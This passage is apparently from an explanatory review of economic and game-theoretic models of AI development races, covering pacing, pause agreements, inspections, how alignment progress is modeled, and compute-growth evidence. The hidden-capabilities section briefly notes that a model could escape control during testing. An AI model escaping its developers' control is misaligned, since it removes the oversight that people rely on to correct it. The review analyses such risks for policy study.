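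For example, suppose each year's worth of full-speed progress above the threshold adds 0.8 percentage points to the yearly hazard, with the other numbers as before. Racing and pacing are then both equilibria whether safety moves at 50 or 99 percent of full speed. But 20 years of racing from the threshold has a 55 percent chance of ending in catastrophe at the lower safety speed and a 1.6 percent chance at the higher one. Faster safety research can therefore be very valuable even where it does not lead anyone to slow down.

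### Hidden capabilities

Firms can only respond to progress they can observe. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between a firm developing a model internally and deploying it, and rivals first see the model at deployment. A firm that has agreed to pace can race in secret during the lag and build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. A longer lag increases what the firm gains by breaking the agreement.

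In the earlier example with a constant hazard and safety at half speed, the longest lag that still allows pacing depends heavily on the hazard. It is about 11 months if the hazard is 3 percent a year and 4.7 years if the hazard is 5 percent. Above 10 percent, pacing is possible at any lag, and below 2.5 percent no amount of openness makes it possible. If profits, hazards and discounting all moved ten times as fast, as they might during an AI takeoff, the first two lags would shrink to about one month and six months.

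This supports letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies and report on models before release, which Fudenberg and Koh suggest an organisation such as METR could do. However, their calculation includes no danger from undeployed models, which is doubtful because a model could escape control during testing. Counting that danger would make secret racing less attractive, because the risk would arrive before the profits.

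### When only development is dangerous and stopping is final

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei both said at the World Economic Forum that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use these remarks to motivate the model in *Racing to Ruin*, which was published two months before the model above. Two firms develop at full speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. All the hazard is step hazard, which comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so it disappears once both firms have stopped, while they keep earning profits from what they have built. In the September model, the danger is state hazard instead.

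If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the frontier ends up between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never made any progress, and the upper limit is where it would stop if its rival were equally capable and had just stopped for good. At the upper limit, each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and also want to stop, so neither has a reason to continue.

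The limits can still allow a high risk of catastrophe. In one of the paper's illustrations, if the unit of time is a year, the hazard starts at 20 percent a year and grows at 40 percent a year. The limits are then about 1.9 and 3.5 years of development, which carry a 44 and a 78 percent chance of catastrophe, respectively. If the firms could commit to stopping together at the date best for both, they would stop after one year, with a 22 percent chance. Rivalry at least doubles the probability of catastrophe in this example, even though both firms are rational and fully informed.

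Suppose instead that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. The rival continues during the delay, so the firm that stops first loses ground and the danger continues. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and catastrophe is certain, although there are still equilibria in which both stop. When detection is fast, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium, and firms overshoot the upper limit by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

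In the paper's example, catastrophe would arrive after one year of racing on average, yet racing forever is an equilibrium only if firms take more than 15 years on average to notice that a rival has stopped. Even if the hazard were only just high enough to make stopping worthwhile, the average delay would have to be longer than five years. These limits are shorter for less patient firms, but it would be surprising if AI developers took that long to notice that a rival had stopped releasing better models. Slow detection alone therefore seems a weak explanation for an endless race.

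Distrust is more damaging. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be one that never stops, whatever its rival does. An ordinary firm that thinks its rival is probably of this type expects to gain little by stopping. When trust is low enough, no firm stops in any equilibrium, so catastrophe is certain even if both firms are ordinary.

With the example's numbers and an average delay of two years, this happens if each firm sees less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. Between 9 and 17 percent, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. Above 17 percent, firms become willing to stop first. At 50 percent, the probability that two ordinary firms race forever is at most about 4 percent. Firms need fairly little trust here because the danger is so high.

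Faster detection can also destroy cooperation. If two firms plan to stop on the same date, each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and waiting for confirmation is less dangerous when news arrives faster. At a trust level of about 8 percent, stopping together is an equilibrium when the average detection delay is longer than 2.3 years or shorter than about seven months, but not in between. It becomes possible again below seven months because a firm that stops first can then expect a quick response. An inspection system that is only moderately fast could therefore be worse than none, though only in a narrow range of trust.

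These results assume that stopping ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where the hazard reached so far lasts forever. A firm then continues as long as the proportional gain in its profit exceeds

(increase in the hazard) / (discount rate + current hazard).

Suppose the discount rate is 5 percent and another year of development adds one percentage point to the yearly hazard. That year reduces a firm's future value by 20 percent if the firm faces no hazard, but by only 5 percent if the hazard is already 15 percent a year. Firms that already expect to lose everything have less reason to be careful, so greater danger prolongs the race. This is the opposite of the September result, where firms can remove the danger by waiting for safety to catch up. Whether fear restrains AI developers may depend on whether they think the danger can still be removed.

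### Three labs competing for a prize

Gan adds rivalry to the takeoff model. Three AI labs each choose a constant share of compute for capability research, so they can't react to one another during the race. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a lab is more likely to win if it arrives earlier. A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

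The racing labs put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a rule that sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff. Under that rule, the takeoff period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent. That chance falls to 4.1 percent if the rule also raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent.

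The common rule nearly halts capability research, allowing it only 0.06 percent of compute. The labs still finish within 69 months because compute doubles every six months, growing about 2,900-fold over that period. If chip production could not sustain that growth for nearly six years, the same rule would cause a much longer delay. When governments tolerate at most 12 months of delay, the best common rule allows 7.7 percent of compute for capability research and leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

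Two forces make labs race faster than they would under a common rule. First, each lab tries to take the lead from the others to win the prize. Second, each lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates, because its research also endangers its two rivals' value. Economists call this a hazard externality.

The table shows what happens when Gan removes one or both forces. Its third column gives the smallest reduction in cumulative hazard that would lead a lab to accept another month of delay.

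| Forces at work | Research share | Reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 0.083 | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 0.028 | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 0.0075 | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 0.0025 | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total reduction from removing both the contest and the hazard externality. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the chance to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards provides only 39 percent of the total reduction. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent.

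The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of its hazard needs three times as large a reduction in that hazard before it will give up any private advantage, including a better chance at the prize. Saying that competition for the prize causes nine tenths of the problem is therefore misleading. When Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, competition's average share drops to 44 percent.

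Gan assumes that labs put 50 percent of their compute into capability research and then works out how sensitive the contest must be for them to choose that share, so the model also doesn't show that a commercial prize would make labs race this hard. If the contest were half as sensitive, labs would choose about 8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent. If it were twice as sensitive, they would put every chip not reserved for safety into capability research, and the chance would be 81 percent.

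Voluntary restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about a quarter of what all three labs could achieve together.

### Publishing every capability finding

Under ideal conditions, open source has the same effect in this model as the common rule. If every lab publishes all its capability findings at once, all labs work from a single shared frontier, so speed no longer helps a lab get ahead and win the prize. Each lab's research also advances the whole industry and makes every lab's systems more dangerous, so a lab that speeds up now takes on risk in proportion to its benefit. The average research share falls to the same 0.06 percent.

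The effect that Gan describes depends on conditions that real open-source releases don't meet. A lab that publishes after a few months has a head start until then, and research that it never publishes can still give it an advantage. The calculation also leaves out foreign rivals, who can read published findings. A lab would therefore not produce the effect by releasing a finished model while keeping the training methods secret, or by releasing it after building its successor. Monitoring how much compute labs use for safety would not produce it either, since this would not make their capability findings public.

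### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed to internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

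Gan uses the accord as a test case. Every lab can still choose its research share, so each gains as much as before by speeding up. The accord can lower the risk only by making labs do more or better safety work, and labs offset part of that benefit by racing faster in response.

If the audits led every lab to raise its safety share to 25 percent and research shares stayed at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 46 percent. But in Gan's equilibrium, the labs respond by raising their research shares to 75 percent, and the chance falls only to 53.6 percent. If the audits instead made safety research 25 percent more productive, the chance would be 63 percent if research shares stayed at 50 percent and 66 percent once the labs had reacted.

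The response to a higher safety share is implausibly large, since a lab that used 75 percent of its compute for capability research and 25 percent for safety would have none left for customers. Labs do this in the model because their payoff doesn't include customer revenue. Real companies need that revenue, so they would probably speed up less. The model also can't measure how well the four layers of oversight would work, including whether an auditor could stop a dangerous training run. It better supports the conclusion that improving safety practices doesn't remove the incentive to race, even when it makes the race safer.

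### Verified restraint between countries

A common rule for American labs would not cover foreign ones. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause agreement between two countries, one six months behind the other. The follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader halts, the supply of these ideas runs out as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months rather than six to catch up.

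This gives the leader a year to discover and respond to a secret advance that begins at the start of a pause. But compute keeps growing during the pause even if both countries comply, so the leader has less time to respond if cheating starts later, although the capability gap hasn't changed. A follower that starts cheating after 12 months needs 8.6 months to reach the frozen frontier, and one that starts after 24 months needs 5.7.

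A shorter window makes deterrence more expensive because inspectors have to find violations faster. In the main example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A country caught in time gets only the 1.0 from the race. Cheating therefore brings no gain if the chance of being caught in time is at least 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent. With a 12-month window, inspectors reach that chance if they take no more than about 31 months on average to find a continuing violation.

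Each country will pay for inspections only up to what it gains from cooperating. In the example, that amount pays for inspections that take 18 months on average to detect cheating, which is enough to deter it as long as the window is at least 6.9 months. The window shrinks to that length after 18.9 months, and from then on the inspections that countries are willing to pay for no longer deter cheating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If the follower also commits to match the leader's safety research and inspectors can verify this, the agreement can last 25.5 months.

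All these periods are shorter than the five-year pause (2035 to 2040) in the AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement between the United States and China. In this model, an agreement that stopped compute growth as well as capability research would avoid the problem, because the follower's catch-up time would no longer fall.

The dates shouldn't guide policy directly, because Gan had no evidence of how much countries value survival and control. The example also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. If finishing the takeoff first is what matters, a secret advance by the follower would not be decisive, because the leader would still finish first after restarting. A threshold that only removes the incentive to cheat is also weak protection, since a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of succeeding.

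Even a pause that both countries respect has very uncertain benefits. If the danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff, a 24-month pause with safety research lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent. If the follower still has to go through its own takeoff, the chance after the same pause is 79 percent. To avoid the second outcome, the agreement would have to continue after the leader finishes, or the leader's AI would have to protect both countries.

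### Safety progress, unequal rivals and losses to everyone else

Developers can't freely choose how much safety research to do in any of these models. In the September model, safety progresses at the same speed whether firms race or pause. A pause could speed up safety if researchers got the freed chips, or slow it down if they had no new models to study. In the numerical example with a hazard of 3 percent a year, firms can sustain pacing if safety moves at half speed. If pacing cut safety to 30 percent of full speed, sustaining it would require a hazard of at least 3.5 percent, so firms would go back to racing. If pacing raised the speed to 70 percent, a hazard of 1.5 percent would be enough. Gan fixes the safety share because customers are worth nothing to the labs in that model, so labs that could choose would move all of their customers' compute into safety research.

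The firms in the model also have identical incentives, although one may start ahead of the other. In reality, a leader and a struggling competitor might value speed very differently. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a permanent race can sustain pacing only if each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing. The firm with the most to gain from growth is therefore the obstacle to pacing. Suppose one firm's profit would grow by 30 percent a year at full speed instead of 20, before subtracting the effect of its rival. That firm would prefer a joint race at any hazard below 7.5 percent a year, while the other would prefer one only below 2.5 percent. A government might then achieve more by changing the first firm's incentives than by persuading the industry as a whole.

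By contrast, an agreement is harder to enforce between more equal countries. Gan finds that a follower six months behind the leader but with as much compute could catch up in 4.4 months. At the example's monitoring costs, that is too little time for an agreement to work even on the first day.

All four models count only the payoffs to the developers or the two governments, so harm to other people doesn't affect anyone's choice. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that firms would find it easier to pace if they cared about that harm. If a catastrophe cost each firm ten times the value of its future profits, the hazard needed for pacing in the example would fall from 2.5 to 0.25 percent a year. Liability for harm to others could impose such a cost if the firm could still pay. If a catastrophe would leave no courts or companies behind, a government would have to charge firms for the risk in advance.

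Gan's common rule has the same limitation, because it maximises only the joint payoff of the three labs. Counting the people a catastrophe would harm would justify even more caution, while counting the customers who would wait 69 months for the most capable AI would justify less.

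## What changes when the same case is put into different models

The models disagree partly because they use different numbers. Putting the same numbers into each one shows how much of the disagreement comes from the form of the model. The calculations in this section are original and illustrative, except for results credited to a named author.

| Model | What alignment is | How compute enters | What a pause does | When danger ends |
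|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing hazards | An event at a random date | Can raise the hazard of catastrophe, of a solution, or both | Gives researchers time to find a solution, while existing systems stay dangerous | When a lasting solution arrives |
| Forum comparisons of dates | A guessed date | Not at all | Postpones catastrophe but not alignment | When alignment arrives first |
| Growth models | Safety goods that society pays for | Not at all | Leaves existing technology dangerous | Gradually, as society gets richer |
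| Gan's takeoff model | A stock of knowledge | Its amount drives capability and its share drives safety | Adds knowledge, while existing systems stay dangerous | When the takeoff period ends |
| Races with one choice | A level of care | Through budgets or prices, in some versions | No pause is possible | When someone wins |
| Fudenberg and Koh's September model | A moving threshold | Not at all | Lets safety catch up, with danger until it does | Whenever capability is at or below the threshold |

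Few of these models include compute explicitly. To study compute using the others, a modeler first has to decide which parts of the model it would speed up, and that decision often determines the result.

### The same rate of safety progress

Suppose AI carries a constant hazard of catastrophe, c, and safety research progresses at a monthly rate σ. The rate means something different in each form:

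- If alignment is an event, researchers solve it at a random date, with a hazard of σ.
- If it is a stock, knowledge steadily shrinks the hazard, which is c × e^(−σt) after t months.
- If it is a threshold, safety catches up with capability after exactly 1/σ months and the danger ends.

Let r = c/σ. In the event model, the competing-hazards formula gives a probability of catastrophe of c/(c + σ), which equals r/(1 + r). In the stock model, the shrinking hazard adds up to c/σ, or r, over all time. In the threshold model, a hazard of c lasting 1/σ months also adds up to r. The stock and threshold models therefore both give a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−r).

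| r | Event | Stock or threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 39% |
| 1.39 (ln 4) | 58% | 75% |
| 3 | 75% | 95% |

The form hardly matters when the danger is small, but at r = ln 4 it changes the answer by 17 percentage points.

Average exposure is the same in every column. A random solution takes 1/σ months on average, so the hazard that would build up before it arrives also averages r. The event form gives a lower risk because its solution date varies. As cumulative hazard grows, the probability of catastrophe rises more and more slowly, so an early solution lowers the risk more than an equally late one raises it. This is an example of Jensen's inequality. If the cumulative hazard is equally likely to be 0 or 2.77, the probability of catastrophe is 0 or 94 percent, which averages 47 percent. A fixed hazard of 1.39, the average of the two, gives 75 percent.

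If a solution takes several equal steps, the probability of catastrophe falls between those in the event model and the threshold model. When n steps together take 1/σ months on average, the probability is 1 − (1 + r/n)^(−n). At r = ln 4, this is 58 percent for one step, 65 percent for two and 73 percent for ten. With more steps, the total time becomes more predictable and the probability approaches the threshold model's 75 percent.

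The gaps between the models' results are much larger when danger rises steeply. In Gan's takeoff scenario, the hazard without any safety knowledge rises from 0.0047 to 5.6 per month. The next table keeps that hazard and the 18-month takeoff period, and changes only how alignment is modelled. The higher rate, 0.086, is the safety yield that Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's example.

| Monthly rate of safety progress | Event | Stock | Threshold |
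|---|---|---|---|
| 0.086 | 34% | 75% | 25% |
| 0.043 | 57% | 94% | Over 99% |

At the higher rate, the threshold is reached in month 11.6, before most of the danger, and safety is assumed to stay ahead from then on. At half that rate, it is reached in month 23, five months after the takeoff period ends, and gives no protection. The event form is less sensitive to the rate because researchers always have some chance of an early solution. At the higher rate, they have a 73 percent chance of solving alignment within the first 15 months.

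Replacing the stock with an event while keeping the same σ would therefore cut the estimated risk by more than half, with no new evidence about AI. A rate fitted to one form of the model shouldn't be used in another without refitting.

### A twelve-month pause

A policymaker may start from an overall risk estimate, such as 75 percent, and ask how much a pause would reduce it. Suppose each form gives a risk of 75 percent without a pause. Now suppose developers pause for 12 months at the start while safety research continues at a rate of 0.086, and assume for now that there is no danger during the pause.

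If alignment is an event, there is a 36 percent chance that researchers haven't solved it when the pause ends. In that case, the original race begins, with its 75 percent risk, so the overall risk is 0.36 × 75 percent, or about 27 percent. If alignment is a stock, the year of research multiplies the cumulative hazard by 0.36, as in Gan's fit, and the risk is about 39 percent. If alignment is a threshold, research needs only 11.6 months to catch up, so the year-long pause eliminates the risk.

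The pause scales the probability of catastrophe in the event form and the hazard in the stock form. The two forms give nearly the same result when the risk is small. A 10 percent risk falls to 3.6 percent in the event form and 3.7 percent in the stock form. But a 95 percent risk falls to 34 percent in the event form and only to 66 percent in the stock form. People who are very pessimistic about AI will therefore find a pause much more attractive if they think of alignment as a single event.

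Existing AI systems remain dangerous during a real pause. The table adds a state hazard that applies until the pause ends or alignment succeeds, whichever comes first. In the stock form, safety knowledge also reduces this hazard as the pause goes on.

| Initial state hazard during the pause | Event | Stock | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 39% | 0% |
| 0.00235 a month | 28% | 40% | 3% |
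| 0.18 a month | 68% | 84% | 88% |

The middle row uses the hazard that Gan assumes at the start of the takeoff period. That hazard makes little difference, partly because the knowledge gained during the year reduces the exposure to the equivalent of 7.5 months at the initial rate. In the bottom row, the same pause reduces the risk if alignment is modeled as an event but increases it if alignment is modeled as a stock or a threshold.

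In the event form, a pause helps as long as the state hazard is below σ × P/(1 − P), where P is the risk without a pause. That limit is 0.26 a month here. In the stock and threshold forms, the limit is the original cumulative hazard times σ, or 0.12 a month. Two people who agree on the current danger, the risk without a pause and the speed of safety research could therefore still disagree about whether to pause if they use different forms of the model.

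### Twice as much compute

Now suppose every developer has twice as much compute at every date and divides it in the same way as before.

| Model | Risk with doubled compute | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Competing hazards | Same in the long run if both hazards respond equally | Which hazard responds more strongly to compute |
| Forum comparisons of dates | Same as written, but higher if AI arrives sooner | Whether alignment arrives sooner too |
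| Growth models | Slightly lower if all technology advances | Whether safety keeps pace |
| Gan's takeoff model | Higher | Whether safety learning depends on the share or the amount of compute |
| Races with one choice | Higher, lower or the same | How safety and danger respond to compute, or how many firms compete |
| Fudenberg and Koh's September model | Can jump if firms stop pacing | Whether the hazard grows as fast as the reward for speed |

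In the competing-hazards example, the hazard is 1 percent a month for catastrophe and 3 percent a month for solving alignment, and both grow with the square root of compute. Doubling compute leaves the long-run risk of catastrophe at 25 percent but raises the risk within 24 months from 15 to 19 percent.

In Gan's takeoff model, doubling compute shortens the takeoff period from 18 to 14.4 months. Gan assumes that the pace of safety research depends on its share of compute, which doesn't change, so less safety knowledge accumulates over the shorter takeoff. The final stock falls from 1.55 to 1.24 units, and the risk rises from 75 to about 82 percent. The risk is nearly the same, 81 percent, when labs almost double their capability compute by raising its share from 50 to 95 percent.

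If safety learning grows with the amount of compute instead, the risk rises only from 59 to 61 percent. It still rises because half of the learning doesn't depend on compute. If all of it did, developers would reach each capability level with as much knowledge as before and spend less time at that level, so the risk would fall.

These results assume that developers spend half of the additional compute on capability research. A developer could instead keep its original schedule, which would now take 25 percent of its compute rather than 50, and move the freed 25 percent into safety research. The risk in Gan's model would then fall from 75 to about 41 percent, even with learning based on shares. More compute is therefore dangerous in this model mainly when developers use it to speed up capability research.

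Jensen and colleagues find that, in races where developers choose once, cheaper compute makes identical competitors less safe only if performance scales faster than safety. A large enough compute subsidy to a single developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, and when developers differ in productivity, subsidising the more productive one is often better. Subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes disaster more likely.

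Armstrong and colleagues' model does not include compute, but wider capability gaps between teams could represent extra compute. If two teams are fully hostile and their capabilities are public, doubling the range of capabilities lowers the chance of disaster from 67 to 42 percent.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the result depends on how firms respond. In the earlier example with safety at half speed, firms can sustain pacing only if the hazard is at least 2.5 percent a year. Suppose the hazard is 3 percent and doubled compute lets firms develop 41 percent faster. The minimum hazard rises to 4.6 percent if safety progress doesn't speed up, and to 3.5 percent if it also speeds up by 41 percent. Either way, firms that could have paced safely now race, with a 26 percent chance of catastrophe over ten years. If the hazard also rose by 41 percent, to 4.2 percent a year, firms could pace again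 if safety progress sped up by the same amount.

### The case for and against each form

A competing-hazards model suits cases where a single breakthrough could be decisive, such as a method that keeps AI systems aligned however capable they become. The formula needs only two rates, but it doesn't count partial progress. A simple version can also overstate the benefit of waiting, because it ignores that failing to find a solution is evidence that alignment may be harder than assumed. If there is an even chance that alignment is unsolvable, with the same average σ and the same risk without a pause, a year without danger lowers the risk from 75 percent to only 53 percent, compared with 27 percent when σ is known.

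Guessed dates help show what people believe, but they are a poor guide to policy unless the forecaster also explains what would make each date earlier or later. The growth models suit questions about slower changes, such as whether richer societies will choose to protect themselves.

A stock describes most current safety work better than a single event does, because that work progresses gradually. A model with a stock can be used to value an extra month of research or an extra percentage point of compute, which is impossible in a model with only two dates. But the smooth curve leaves out luck. It also never reaches zero, so a developer that keeps operating dangerous systems needs either unending safety progress or a separate reason for the danger to stop.

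A threshold suits a standard that developers must meet, such as being able to detect deception before they deploy a model, because it allows for the possibility that almost meeting the standard isn't enough. A regulator can also base a rule on a threshold if someone can measure whether a system meets the standard. But a small error about when safety will catch up can turn a safe policy into a very dangerous one. Fudenberg and Koh allow the hazard to rise gradually above the threshold, which reduces this problem.

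Questions about incentives require game models, since no other form explains why a developer would accept a pause. For example, Fudenberg and Koh find that patience favours pacing if the hazard rises with the gap between capability and safety, because patient firms care more about the greater danger later in a race. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, patience doesn't affect which equilibria exist.

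Games can still give different results for the effect of adding competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, whereas Gan gives every lab its own compute. In Gan's model, two labs put 11 percent of their compute into capability research and face a 53 percent risk, while three put in 50 percent and face a 75 percent risk. These figures assume that a new lab doesn't add to the industry's total hazard if everyone's research share stays the same. If each lab adds its own hazard instead, labs may slow down as more enter, but the total risk still rises in Gan's examples. A merger and a ban on new entrants could therefore have different effects even if they leave the same number of labs.

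### Gradual progress with a possible breakthrough

Alignment could improve gradually and still end in a breakthrough. A mixed model keeps the stock of knowledge and adds a hazard b for a discovery that removes all remaining danger. If the hazard of catastrophe before any progress is constant, the probability of catastrophe is

P = ∫₀^∞ c × e^(−σt) × exp(−r(1 − e^(−σt)) − bt) dt.

The product of the first two factors is the hazard after t months of gradual progress, and the last factor is the chance that neither catastrophe nor a breakthrough has happened yet. The result reduces to the stock form's 1 − e^(−r) when there are no breakthroughs, and to the event form's c/(c + b) when there is no gradual progress.

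| Breakthrough hazard | Constant danger before safety progress | Gan's takeoff scenario |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 1% a month | 70% | 65% |
| 3% a month | 61% | 49% |

The possibility of a breakthrough reduces risk more in the takeoff scenario because the danger comes late, leaving over a year for a breakthrough to happen first. At 1 percent a month, the chance of a breakthrough within 18 months is only 16 percent, but it lowers the risk by ten percentage points.

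Adding breakthroughs to the model barely changes the value of an early pause. With a breakthrough hazard of 1 percent a month, the 12-month pause that Gan used to fit σ lowers the risk from 65 to 31 percent, compared with 75 to 40 percent without breakthroughs. Possible breakthroughs leave less risk for the pause to remove, but the pause also gives researchers another year to find one.

The mixed model can also help decide how to divide safety research between steady improvements and long shots. In the takeoff scenario, slowing gradual progress by a tenth raises the risk from 75 to 80 percent. Moving the effort behind that tenth to a long shot would be worthwhile if it added a breakthrough hazard of more than about 0.4 percent a month, or roughly a 7 percent chance of success over the takeoff period.

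## What is known about the numbers the models need

The evidence for the numbers these models need is very uneven. Developers' accounts show roughly how much compute they buy and how much of it serves customers, but nobody has a comparable record of how much safety research reduces danger, or of how dangerous AI is to begin with.

### How fast compute grows

Gan assumes that a developer's compute doubles every six months. The most detailed recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which published its accounts in October 2026 before a planned sale of shares. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) describes the filing as the first real look at the company's finances. Anthropic spent $1.39 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025 and $5.56 billion a year later, two doublings in twelve months. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net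 Loss* gives first-half spending of $2.33 billion in 2025 and $8.95 billion in 2026, a doubling about every 6.2 months.

Gan calls this a fast case, because Anthropic was among the fastest-growing developers that year and growth in spending is not the same as growth in chips. The compute used to train leading models has grown at a similar rate, which the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 at four- to fivefold a year. But training runs can grow faster than a developer's stock of chips if the developer uses a larger share of its chips for each run or trains for longer.

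Anthropic's compute contracts are large enough for its spending to keep growing fast for about another year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the company's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. That is over 4.5 times its spending rate in the second quarter of 2026. Spending that doubled every six months would reach that level in about 13 months. NDTV Profit points out that such contracts can require a company to pay for capacity it doesn't fully use. This makes it more plausible that compute would keep growing through a short pause, as assumed in the model.

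The table shows the effects of slower growth. In every row, the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed, with half of compute used for capability research.

| Compute doubles every | Takeoff period if the research share is halved | Research share needed to follow the old path a year late |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 22.1 months | 12.5% |
| 12 months | 23.4 months | 25% |
| 20 months | 24.1 months | 33% |
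| Never | 25.5 months | 50% |

Slower growth in compute slightly lengthens the delay to AI from a cut in research. It does more harm to the policy of learning first and then replaying development, because that policy depends on having a lot of spare compute after a year's wait.

The assumption is hardest to believe for very long slowdowns. Under the common rule for three labs, each lab's compute grows about 2,900-fold over 69 months. A developer starting from Anthropic's mid-2026 spending would end up spending about $64 trillion a year at constant prices, roughly half of the world's current output. If the price of compute halved every two years, it would still spend about $9 trillion a year. Compute would almost certainly grow more slowly than assumed, so the 69-month figure is better read as "nearly stop" than as a forecast of when the takeoff would end.

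### How developers divide their compute

Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. The calculation is correct, and Tom's Hardware gets the same result from the same filing.

| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
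| Serving paying customers, at most | 44% | 27% |
| Free access, at most (estimate) | 5% | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | 51% | 66% |

It is less clear whether this puts capability research above 64 percent, the share at which it becomes the better source of safety compute. The 73 percent also includes free users, safety research and Anthropic's own everyday use of its models. Subtracting the largest estimate for free access leaves 66 percent. If about 6 percent of that is safety research, 62 percent remains for capability research and internal use together. With no spending on free access, the figure would be 69 percent. These estimates fall on both sides of 64 percent, and both still include internal use, which nobody outside the company knows the size of.

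Gan has another argument for taking the compute from capability research. Anthropic says that customers have wanted more compute than it could supply and that it puts frontier research first. It apparently values a chip more for research than for the revenue it would earn from customers, partly because research keeps it ahead of rivals. A regulator who also counted the risk of catastrophe would value that research less.

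The shares also change quickly. Estimates that Gan cites put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, but the model holds these shares constant for the whole takeoff period. This may not matter much for the overall risk. When Gan refits the race so that labs choose to put 75 percent of their compute into capability research instead of 50, the chance of catastrophe rises only from 75 to 79 percent. When they put in 25 percent, the chance is 66 percent.

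### Safety shares and safety pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week. If research takes around two thirds of Anthropic's compute, safety's share of the total is about 4 percent, close to the 5 percent Gan assumes. The estimate relies on rough labels for that week's work. The filing says that Anthropic plans and assesses its compute as a whole rather than by individual workload, so an auditor would have little to check the figure against.

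In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on aligning superintelligent AI, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received that much. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month.

Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, it would have mattered less over time because it was fixed at a fifth of the company's 2023 compute. If OpenAI's compute doubled every six months, that amount would be 5 percent of the total after one year and less than 0.1 percent after four. A pledge meant to keep up with capability research has to be a share of current compute.

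*Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, calls for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6 percent is less than a fifth of that. If the proposal were applied to compute in Gan's model, and customers kept their 45 percent, capability research would get about 37 percent and safety research about 18 percent. The takeoff period would then last 19.8 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 47 percent, provided that safety research is as productive as the model assumes.

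### Returns to research compute and help from AI

Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of research compute (ε = 1/2) and that AI's help makes research ten times as productive by the end of the takeoff period. The two effects are hard to separate in records of past progress because compute and AI's abilities have grown together.

Suppose a developer's research compute quadruples in a year and its rate of progress doubles. This fits an ε of 1/2 with no extra help from AI. It also fits an ε of 1/4 if AI made research 1.4 times as productive, or an ε of 1 if research became half as productive because the easy discoveries had already been made.

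These explanations are consistent with the same history but imply different effects from a slowdown. If the developer halves its research share, the 18-month takeoff period grows by 2.6 months if ε is 1/4, 4.1 months if it is 1/2 and 5.4 months if it is 1. Telling the explanations apart would require observing a developer that changed its research compute while its models stayed the same. The pauses of summer 2026 were changes of roughly this kind, but they lasted only weeks.

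The value of ε also affects whether compute for safety should come from capability research or from customers. Gan varies one input at a time and finds that capability research is always the better source if ε is below 0.31, and customers always are if it is above 0.85. The choice depends less on how much AI helps with research. Whether AI makes research three or thirty times as productive, the better source still depends on how much compute customers can use after the takeoff period.

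A tenfold rise in productivity is a demanding assumption, because AI would have to remove 90 percent of the time research takes if the research were otherwise done in the same way. If coding had taken half the time, an AI that wrote all of a developer's code instantly would only double the speed of research. The other half might be spent waiting for experiments to finish, which depends on chips. A developer's report that AI writes most of its code is therefore weak evidence for a tenfold rise, although AI might also speed up research by finding better experiments, so that fewer are needed.

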